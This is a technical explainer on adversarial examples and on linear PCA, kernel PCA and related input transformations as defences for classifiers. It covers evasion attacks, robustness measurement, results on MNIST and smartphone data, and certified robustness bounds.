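# Kernel PCA and other nonlinear feature transformations as defences against adversarial examples

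## Evasion attacks and the idea of transforming the input first

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual illustration is a photograph that anyone can still recognise but an image classifier mislabels. Making such inputs against a trained classifier is called an evasion attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the early known instances to 1988, with work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups showed that the linear classifiers used in spam filters have adversarial examples. In 2013 two more groups independently worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks.

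Researchers have since proposed many defences, some of which transform the input before classifying it. The aim is to remove the attacker's change while keeping the information needed to classify the input. The simplest such transformation is principal component analysis (PCA), a linear map. Kernel PCA, autoencoders and clustering are related nonlinear methods.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

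Write x for the input (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. In practice, the attacker tries to make a loss L(x + δ, y) as large as the budget allows, where L rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label y falls. The attacker uses a loss because the predicted label jumps from one class to another and so has no useful gradient.

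The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of two pixels by two, adding 0.1 to all four pixels gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.2. Adding 0.2 to only one pixel gives 0.2 in both norms. An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 therefore allows either change, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the first.

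Robustness figures in different norms are not comparable, because on real images the usual budgets allow changes of very different sizes. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 values. The most common budget for these pictures is an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that benchmarks often set for the same pictures.

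In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a reason why a change as small as eight brightness steps can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel up or down by ε, matching the sign of its weight, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, m = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the total rises by 3.92, although the average pixel contributes only 0.005. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. There are rival explanations, and there is still no consensus according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

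The fast gradient sign method is that trick turned into an attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes one step of size ε in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this one step drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%. (People can still read the digits at that budget, since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.)

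Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the result back to the nearest point inside the budget after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, their networks had usable gradients, and putting a transformation in front of a network can make its gradients unusable, which is known as gradient masking.

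The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that shrinks as the correct class loses its lead over the others.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use an optimiser or keep their perturbations small. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful cases. Attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without an optimiser. The small-norm setting is a research convention whose main advantage is that it is exact enough to measure.

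### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the yardstick

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Every budget includes leaving the input unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it can be much lower. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

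Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. Some inputs may survive only because the attack was weak, so true robust accuracy is no higher than this count indicates and may be much lower. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks on a small undefended MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. A single gradient step succeeded on 41% of the digits that the network had classified correctly, and the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on about 65%. The stronger attack therefore lowered the same network's apparent robustness from 59% to about 35%. Establishing a lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the prediction for a given input.

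The defence against which to judge all others is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it learns and training it on the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the model's parameters θ and the attacker:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the evasion attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the method practical by generating training examples with a one-step attack, which cut one network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

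The figures have risen since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every entry against the same set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the 98 entries in its category average only 87.49% and 53.44%. Their clean accuracy is also, on average, 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

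NIST lists three classes of defence that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer) and formal verification. Input transformations are not among them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) write that few defences have proved effective apart from robust training, including its certified variants. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and according to *NADD* (2026), it works poorly against kinds of attack that were absent from training. These two weaknesses are a large part of the case for trying other defences.

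### Putting a transformation in front

A defended classifier has the form f(g(x)), where g is the transformation and f the classifier behind it. Four kinds of g matter most:

- PCA finds the directions along which the training data vary most and keeps only an input's coordinates along the first few of them.
- Kernel PCA does the same in the feature space of a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product in that space, so that its components can be curved functions of the input.
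- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an input and then rebuild it from the compressed version.
- Clustering, used for discretisation, replaces each pixel or patch by the nearest of a small set of values called codewords.

One use of g is to produce new features. Bhagoji and colleagues applied a matrix B to the training data and trained a new classifier on the output, so the whole system is f(Bx). Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) used the same arrangement in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, with a small network on top of a PCA projection. In this arrangement, f never receives raw pixels, and g can output far fewer numbers than it takes in.

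Purification leaves the classifier f unchanged. The map g takes an image and returns another image, ideally with the adversarial perturbation removed, and f labels the result. *NADD* takes this approach, using a generative model as g. Purification is attractive in practice because the owner of a large classifier does not have to retrain it.

Finally, a detector uses g to decide whether to trust the input. If an autoencoder trained on ordinary images reconstructs a picture badly, the picture may be unusual enough to reject. A system that can reject inputs as well as classify them can also wrongly reject a legitimate input, an error that clean accuracy alone does not capture.

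### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure for f(g(x)) means little unless we know what the attacker knew about the system. The weakest attacker does not know that g exists. This attacker mounts a transfer attack by training a copy of the undefended classifier, computing adversarial examples on the copy and submitting them to the real system. Bhagoji and colleagues call this setting "classifier mismatch" and also tested attackers who guess the network's architecture wrongly.

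A white-box attacker has every parameter of both f and g and can run PGD on the two together. An adaptive attacker also designs the attack around the particular g. NIST reasonably defines adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack, but the distinction matters in practice because someone with all the parameters can run a standard attack and still fail for a technical reason. For example, JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to move in. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

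A defence can lose most of its measured accuracy once the attacker adapts to it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a test on web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy under attack was 40.0% (interval 28.3 to 51.7) when the attacker was unaware of the defence and 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) when the attacker adapted to it. Added random noise did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small and the intervals wide, but the two JPEG intervals do not overlap. NIST also cites one paper in which adaptive attacks broke 13 published defences.

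### The low-dimensional surface

The common reason for expecting some g to remove an attacker's change and spare the rest is a hypothesis about geometry. Most lists of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as images, and those that look like a cat or a lorry may lie near a thin, curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions by one measure and about 10 by another, which leaves roughly 3,050 directions that lead off the surface.

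Training data constrain a classifier on the surface where the data lie, but hardly at all off it. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that adversarial examples follow naturally, because the decision boundary separates the classes correctly along the surface but passes very close to it in other directions. They argue that each dimension beyond those of the surface gives the attacker another direction in which to move off it.

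A two-dimensional example shows both the problem and the proposed defence. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ labels both points correctly, but moving the second point down by 0.11, to (1, −0.11), flips its label. If g sets x₂ to zero before classification, the vertical move has no effect, and the attacker has to move the point a distance of 1 along the axis. The transformation makes the required move about ten times as large without reducing accuracy on clean data.

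Several defences start from this picture. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites Meng and Chen (2017) and Samangouei and colleagues (2018), and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites Jha and colleagues (2020), who tried to learn the surface to detect inputs that lie off it. Some of Salvatore and colleagues' measurements also fit the picture. In a standard network, the inputs it confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, and across 18 networks a smaller spread correlated with higher robust accuracy. But those networks owed their robustness to training, so the correlation does not show that adding a projection in front of a network would have the same effect.

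An attacker might defeat this defence by staying on the surface. If the two classes in the toy case sat at −0.05 and 0.05, a small horizontal move would change the label, and g would not remove it because g is designed to preserve variation along the surface. Stutz and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples on the surface and regard them as generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on inputs that might have occurred without an attacker. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along the surface succeeded more often than attacks that left it. Those attacks were approximate, since the true surface of natural images is unknown. For the same reason, the defender has to estimate g from training data, and the attacker can exploit errors in that estimate as well as the variation g correctly preserves.

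PCA is a crude estimate of this sort because it can only keep a flat subspace, and the surface is presumably curved. Experiments also led Bhagoji and colleagues to consider alternatives to linear PCA. It helped several of their classifiers but gave only a marginal gain for a convolutional network, which relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. They suspected that the projection was destroying those patterns, and suggested autoencoders and kernel PCA as replacements for future work.

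## Linear PCA, where the best attack can be calculated

*Dimensionality Reduction as a Defense against Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2017) proposed PCA as a defence that works with many kinds of classifier. A later version of the paper, with a fourth author, appeared the same year as *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*.

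The defender projects the training data onto its top k principal components, the k directions of greatest variance, and trains a new classifier on the resulting coordinates. Every test input goes through the same projection. MNIST digits have 784 pixels, and 331 components keep 99% of their variance, but the defence works best with far fewer, usually between 30 and 100.

### Why it helps a linear classifier

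Suppose a linear classifier gives an input x the score wᵀx + b and picks one of two classes according to the sign of the score. A change δ alters the score by wᵀδ. Among all changes of the same ℓ2 length ε, the most effective one points straight along the weight vector w, or straight against it, and it moves the score by ε‖w‖₂. The smallest change that brings the input to the boundary therefore has length

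$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because the score and the norm grow together. A weight's usefulness depends on how much it adds to the score compared with how much it adds to the norm.

Low-variance components do badly on that comparison. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one component and 0.1 along another, the second needs a weight ten times as large to have the same influence on a typical score. The attacker isn't limited to the natural range of the data and can move the input along the second component as far as the budget allows, changing the score ten times as much as the same movement along the first would.

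For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 5) and b = 0 gives the input (1, 0.1) a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The norm of the weights is √26, or about 5.1, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has length 1.5/5.1, or about 0.29. This change moves the second coordinate from 0.10 to −0.19 and the first by only 0.06. If the defender drops the second direction, the score falls by a third to 1, but the norm also falls to 1, so the smallest successful change has length 1, about 3.4 times as large as before.

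Dropping a direction can also make the classifier easier to attack. With weights (1, 1) and input (1, 1), the smallest change that flips the classification has size 1.41, and this falls to 1 when the second direction is dropped. So the defence only works if the discarded components had large weights relative to their contribution to the score.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested this by training a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier designed to find the boundary with the widest gap between classes, on all 784 MNIST pixels. They then compared its weight on each component with that component's variance. The first component had the largest weight because it is by far the most useful. Among the others, the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew, which fits the argument.

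They also expected low-variance components to carry patterns that hold in the training set by accident and fail on new data. This is plausible for digits, but PCA does not guarantee it, because PCA never uses the labels. Two classes could differ mainly along a low-variance direction, and the projection would then discard the information that separates them.

### The same weakness in other settings

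A year earlier, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had described the problem geometrically. Tanay and Griffin take a flat boundary between two classes and tilt it along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Almost every point stays on the same side, but the boundary runs close to all of them. In one example, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points, but it cuts the typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

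Trained classifiers tilt in this way, but how far depends on regularisation, the penalty that training puts on large weights. Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to tell 3s from 7s at seven penalty strengths, and measured the angle between each weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees under the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker penalties, the SVM overfitted by relying on low-variance components.

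This complicates the case for PCA, since a stronger penalty may provide some of the same protection without any projection. One of Tanay and Griffin's more heavily regularised SVMs, with an error rate of 2.7%, misclassified 99% of the test digits only when the ℓ2 change reached 4.6. The undefended SVM of Bhagoji and colleagues reached 99% at 0.5. The figures are not strictly comparable, because telling 3s from 7s is easier than telling ten digits apart, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. Bhagoji and colleagues maintain, however, that linear transformations allow trade-offs between security and accuracy that are usually unavailable.

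Neural networks have a further problem with directions in which the data do not vary at all. A regularised linear SVM gives these directions zero weight, but Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that a small network trained in the standard way does not. Their networks have one hidden layer of units that output zero for any negative input, and the training data lie exactly in a linear subspace. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to a unit's weights, so the weights change only within that subspace. In directions perpendicular to it, they keep their random initial values.

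The network therefore responds to directions that never mattered during training. Suppose the input has d dimensions, of which the data leave ℓ unused, and a of the m hidden units are active for a given input. With high probability, the gradient of the output along the unused directions has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half of the units are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are unused, that comes to about 0.47. A large gradient alone does not prove that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a small change along the unused directions flips the label if those directions sufficiently outnumber the hidden units. Starting with smaller weights or adding an ℓ2 penalty makes the network less sensitive.

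In this idealised setting, a PCA projection would fully protect against changes that leave the subspace, but real data fit the setting only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 components hold 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 hold 95%, so a defender who keeps 50 also discards directions in which the digits vary.

### The exact attack through a linear map

An attacker who knows about the projection will attack the projection and the classifier together. For a linear classifier this is no harder than attacking the classifier alone. Write the projection as a matrix B, whose rows are the top k components. The score of the whole system is

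$$w^\top (Bx) + b = (B^\top w)^\top x + b,$$

which is again a linear function of the raw pixels, with Bᵀw in place of w. The best attack moves the input along Bᵀw, and the smallest successful change has length

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \frac{|w^\top Bx + b|}{\|B^\top w\|_2}.$$

With ten classes, the attacker computes the same ratio for each wrong class, using the correct class's score minus that class's score, and picks the class with the smallest ratio.

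The vector Bᵀw is a combination of the rows of B, so the best change lies entirely within the components that the defender kept, and the projection removes none of it. The defence protects against an attacker who knows about it only by forcing them to work with components whose weights are smaller.

The formula also removes the usual doubt about whether the attack was strong enough. A researcher can compute the smallest successful change for each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, and the share of digits that a budget of 0.5 cannot flip is the robust accuracy at 0.5, not an upper estimate of it. (The formula does allow pixel values below 0 or above 1, so against an attacker who must submit a valid image the true figure could be slightly higher.)

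Steunou and colleagues state the same result as a certificate and extend it to the ℓ∞ norm, where the sum of the absolute weights replaces their ℓ2 length. In the example with weights (1, 5), the smallest ℓ∞ change is 1.5/6 = 0.25, and dropping the second direction again raises it to 1. They use the certificates to argue for sparse PCA, in which each component uses only a few pixels.

When the classifier behind the projection is nonlinear, the calculation is no longer exact. Steunou and colleagues can show only that the output changes by at most L‖B‖ times the length of the input change, where L is the classifier's maximum sensitivity and ‖B‖ is the most that the projection can stretch a vector. For ordinary PCA and ℓ2 changes, ‖B‖ is 1, so the projection alone does not improve the bound. Any improvement must come from a smaller L in the retrained classifier.

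### Results on digits and phone data

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and on motion-sensor recordings from smartphones that 30 people carried while walking, climbing or descending stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. Each sample in the smartphone data consists of 561 features calculated from the sensor readings, and the classifier has to name the activity. They trained the classifier on data from 21 of the people and tested it on data from the other nine.

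Besides linear SVMs, they tested a fully connected network on the digits. It had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and they attacked it with a single gradient step of fixed ℓ2 length. In the table, attack success is the share of correctly classified test inputs that were misclassified after the attack.

| Data and classifier | Components kept | ℓ2 budget | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
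|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear SVM | 80 | 0.5 | 99.04% | 19.75% | 91.52% | 90.64% |
| Digits, small network | 30 | 1.44 | 91.95% | 43.41% | 97.47% | 96.56% |
| Digits, small network | 30 | 2.05 | 98.02% | 82.25% | 97.47% | 96.56% |
| Phone data, linear SVM | 70 | 1.0 | 99.56% | 91.75% | 96.67% | 94.37% |
| Phone data, linear SVM | 30 | 1.0 | 99.56% | 76.21% | 96.67% | 91.11% |

(The first version of the paper gives the 19.75% for 70 components and the later version for 80. Clean accuracy is almost the same in both cases, at 90.76% and 90.64%.)

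The first row is the strongest result. The share of digits that an attacker can flip at a budget of 0.5 falls by a factor of five, while clean accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. A better attacker cannot overturn this result because it comes from the exact attack.

The defence works less well at larger budgets. At 1.3, the attack still succeeded on about 77% of the digits. Bhagoji and colleagues estimate that a person starts to notice the changes at roughly 1.3 to 1.5, so most digits still have an adversarial example that a person could easily miss. They argue that the changes become easier to see after the projection, and that a system's owner could map the k coordinates back to an image and inspect it. In their pictures of a defended network's inputs, the changes are visible from a budget of about 0.5. This helps somewhat if a person checks the images, but few automatic classifiers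 have someone doing that.

The number of components sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. For the SVM on digits, the best range was 30 to 50 components. Keeping more than 50 added very little clean accuracy, and keeping fewer than 30 added essentially no robustness. With ten components, clean accuracy dropped to 77.79%. This fits the toy examples, in which removing a direction helps only while its weight is large relative to what it adds to the score.

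An attacker who does not know about the projection does far worse than one who does. When Bhagoji and colleagues computed the attack on the undefended SVM and applied it to an SVM with 50 components, it succeeded on 1.85% of the digits at a budget of 1.0, against 99.97% without the defence. A white-box attacker can flip half of the digits on the same defended classifier with a budget of only 0.95. In their introduction, they claim reductions in attack success of "around 2-50×", but the upper end of that range is for attacks transferred from the undefended model. The improvement against white-box attackers is smaller but still substantial, since a budget of only 0.16 flipped half of the digits without the defence.

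The figures for the small network are weaker evidence because a single gradient step is not the best attack on a network, so the true success rates could be well above 43% and 82%. The gain also depended on the norm. With ℓ2 changes, the budget needed to flip the classification of 90% of the digits rose from 1.43 to 2.45 when the network used 30 components. With the fast gradient sign attack, which works in the ℓ∞ norm, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 with 50 components.

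The defence helped least on the phone data. The budget for 90% attack success rose from 0.65 to 0.876 with 70 components. It reached 1.26 with 30 components, but the classifier then lost more than five points of clean accuracy. The first version of the paper labels these attacks as computed on the undefended classifier. If that is right, a white-box attacker would do at least as well, and the figures for the defended classifier in the last two rows are too favourable.

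### Shrinking components instead of deleting them

When PCA keeps 50 components, it leaves component 50 at full strength and removes component 51 entirely. The later version of the paper also tries a gradual alternative called anti-whitening. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, divides each component by its standard deviation so that all of them have the same variance. Anti-whitening instead multiplies each component by a power of its standard deviation, which makes the small ones smaller still. A classifier then needs even larger weights to use them, which regularisation discourages. The regularisation is essential because anti-whitening discards no information, so a classifier free to choose any weights could undo it.

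Preprocessing that favours low-variance components can make a classifier vulnerable to tiny perturbations, and ordinary whitening is an example. Tanay and Griffin whitened their 3s and 7s before training an SVM. Its test error was only 1.5%, but the distance from a digit to its adversarial example was of the order of 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening amplified those traces until they dominated the weights. The ℓ2 penalty used in training did not prevent this because it applied to the rescaled features instead of the pixels.

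### The re-test by Carlini and Wagner

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested the PCA defence against a stronger attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They rebuilt the fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained 26 copies of it on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 components. They attacked each copy with full knowledge of the projection, using the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, in which the attacker must produce a particular wrong label. They measured robustness by the average ℓ2 length of the successful changes.

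The defence made the network harder to attack. The most robust copy kept 25 components, and attacking it took changes nearly three times as large as attacking the copy that kept all 784. Clean accuracy was at least 97% for copies with more than 25 components and fell below that only with fewer.

Carlini and Wagner then compared the best copy with ordinary convolutional networks that had no defence. Almost all of these networks were more robust, and an undefended convolutional network was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Changing the architecture would therefore make a digit classifier more secure than adding PCA would.

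That comparison does not isolate the effect of PCA, because a convolutional network might be more robust for other reasons. So Carlini and Wagner ran a second experiment with the architecture held fixed. Since a convolutional network needs an image as input rather than a list of k coordinates, they projected each image onto the top k components and mapped the result back to an image, a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had also described. Convolutional networks trained on these rebuilt images reached 99% clean accuracy with 25 or more components, but they were no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the originals.

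This result damages the low-variance argument more than the first. If adversarial examples depended on the low-variance components, confining the attacker to the top 25 components should have made them much harder to find for any network. It made no difference for convolutional networks, so those 25 components must have been enough for the attacker. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of restricted change to get past a detector that looks for unusual activity in the last components. The low-variance argument seems to describe a real weakness of linear SVMs and small fully connected networks, but convolutional networks either lack that weakness or can be fooled without it.

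Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence "is not secure against white-box attacks", but Bhagoji and colleagues had not claimed that it was. They said in their abstract that it would raise the resources an attacker needs "by a factor of about two", and they acknowledged that it is insufficient on its own and adds little or nothing to a convolutional network. In the re-test, the gain on the fully connected network was somewhat larger than they had claimed, and convolutional networks again gained little or nothing. The disagreement is mostly about what the defence should be compared with.

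For images, Carlini and Wagner's comparison is the relevant one, because nobody has to use a fully connected network to classify digits. The defence would make more sense for data with no spatial layout, where a convolutional network has no obvious advantage and a simple linear model may be good enough. The 561 phone features have no spatial layout, but the projection still left attack success above 75% at a budget of 1.0, even when it lowered accuracy by more than five points.

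## Kernel PCA on paper: how it works and what can be proved about it

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested replacing linear PCA with kernel PCA, which produces curved components but still needs only linear algebra. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) introduced the method, which amounts to ordinary PCA on a transformed copy of the data. Some guarantees for linear maps carry over to it in a weaker form, but the exact attack does not.

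### The algorithm

A map φ sends every input x to a point φ(x) in a feature space. The kernel gives the inner product of two such points, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, without computing φ itself. For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel (x·y)² equals the inner product of (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂) with the corresponding vector for y, so a plane in this three-dimensional feature space can correspond to an ellipse in the input space. For images of 16 by 16 pixels and the kernel (x·y)⁵, the feature space has about 10¹⁰ dimensions, but computing the kernel takes only one inner product of two 256-dimensional vectors and one fifth power.

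The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

Given m training inputs x₁, …, xₘ, kernel PCA works as follows.

1. Build the kernel matrix K, an m-by-m table with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j.
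2. Centre it. Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean of the data first, but here the mean lies in the feature space, where nobody can write it down. Subtracting from each entry of K its row mean and its column mean, and adding back the overall mean, has the same effect. Call the result K̃.
3. Find the eigenvectors uⱼ of K̃, with K̃uⱼ = λⱼuⱼ, and keep the q of them with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Rescale each one to αⱼ = uⱼ/√λⱼ.
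5. Project a new input x by comparing it with every training input:

$$z_j(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{ij}\, k(x_i, x) + c_j,$$

where cⱼ is a constant that comes from the centring.

Each component is a direction in the feature space, the sum of the centred training points weighted by αⱼ. Its squared length is αⱼᵀK̃αⱼ = λⱼ‖αⱼ‖², so the rescaling in step 4 gives it length 1. Step 5 then computes the usual PCA coordinate, the inner product of the centred φ(x) with that direction.

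Linear PCA cannot find more components than there are pixels, but kernel PCA can find nearly as many as there are training inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues used up to 2,048 components for handwritten digits of 256 pixels, which increased the number of features up to eightfold. With a fifth-power kernel, a linear SVM on those features had an error rate of 4.0%, against 8.9% for a linear SVM on the raw pixels and 8.6% for the best set of linear components. Each new input needs a kernel evaluation with every training input, which takes time and memory on large training sets.

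### An example with two training points

Let the training inputs be the numbers −1 and +1, and let σ = 1. They are 2 apart, so the kernel between them is e⁻² = 0.135. The kernel matrix and its centred version are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.432 & -0.432 \\ -0.432 & 0.432 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The centred matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.865, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Dividing that by √0.865 gives the weights 0.760 and −0.760. The centring constant is zero by symmetry, so the only component is

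$$z(x) = 0.760\,\big[k(-1,x) - k(1,x)\big].$$

The kernel PCA component is 0.658 at −1, 0 at 0 and −0.658 at +1. Between the training points it behaves much like the linear component, which here is −x. Further out, the linear component keeps growing in magnitude, but the kernel PCA component shrinks to −0.103 at 3 and about −0.0003 at 5, because an input that far away resembles neither training point.

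A classifier that uses the sign of z has its boundary at 0, so the smallest change that flips the label of the point −1 has length 1. This known distance makes it easy to check any bound.

### A bound on how far the features can move

The distance between two points in the feature space depends only on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel,

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\|^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

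because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never larger than t. So a change of length ε in the input moves φ(x) by at most ε/σ.

Centring shifts both points equally and leaves their distance alone. The kept components are perpendicular directions of length 1, so by Pythagoras, projecting onto them can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. The feature vector z therefore also moves by at most ε/σ. A linear classifier with score s(x) = w·z(x) + b then changes its score by at most ‖w‖ε/σ, which yields a certificate. No change shorter than

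$$r(x) = \frac{\sigma\,|s(x)|}{\|w\|}$$

can flip the label. With several classes, the same formula applies to the difference between two classes' scores and weights. For an ℓ∞ budget, the radius has to be divided by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same argument to convolutional networks by treating a network as a linear function in a suitable feature space. They can only approximate the norm of that function, whereas a defender using kernel PCA can compute ‖w‖ directly from the trained classifier.

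In the two-point example ‖w‖ = 1, so the certified radius at −1 is 0.66, about two thirds of the true distance. Other kernel widths give different radii:

| Kernel width σ | Feature value at −1 | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.196 | 0.98 | 1 |

With a wide kernel, kernel PCA is almost linear PCA, so the bound is almost exact. With a narrow kernel, where the map is furthest from linear, the bound is only a fourteenth of the true distance.

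The bound is loose at σ = 0.1 because it uses the steepest possible slope everywhere. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) object to global bounds in general on these grounds, since a good classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, and the sharp parts alone determine the bound. They instead use the steepest slope within a ball around the input. In the two-point example, this raises the certified radius from 0.66 to 0.76 at σ = 1, and from 0.07 to 0.16 at σ = 0.1. The steepest slope is easy to find exactly in one dimension, but for a real kernel classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko have to bound a sum over all pairs of training points term by term, and they concede that the result is not very tight.

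The true distance of 1 at σ = 0.1 also makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Halfway to the boundary, at −0.5, the feature is only about 0.000003, so the label depends on the sign of a tiny number. If training had shifted the threshold from 0 to 0.01, the distance to the boundary would fall from 1 to 0.29. The same shift at σ = 1 would lower it only to 0.99. The small certificate understates the distance for this classifier, but it is a fair warning that the distance can be much smaller for very similar ones.

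The choice of kernel matters as well as its width. With σ = 1, an input change of 0.01 moves φ(x) by 0.14 under the exponential kernel exp(−‖x−y‖/σ), fourteen times as far as under the Gaussian kernel, because the exponential kernel's feature distance grows with the square root of a small input change. *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) proves a general result of this kind. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) gives conditions under which feature distance stays proportional to input distance, with the constant equal to the largest value of a derivative.

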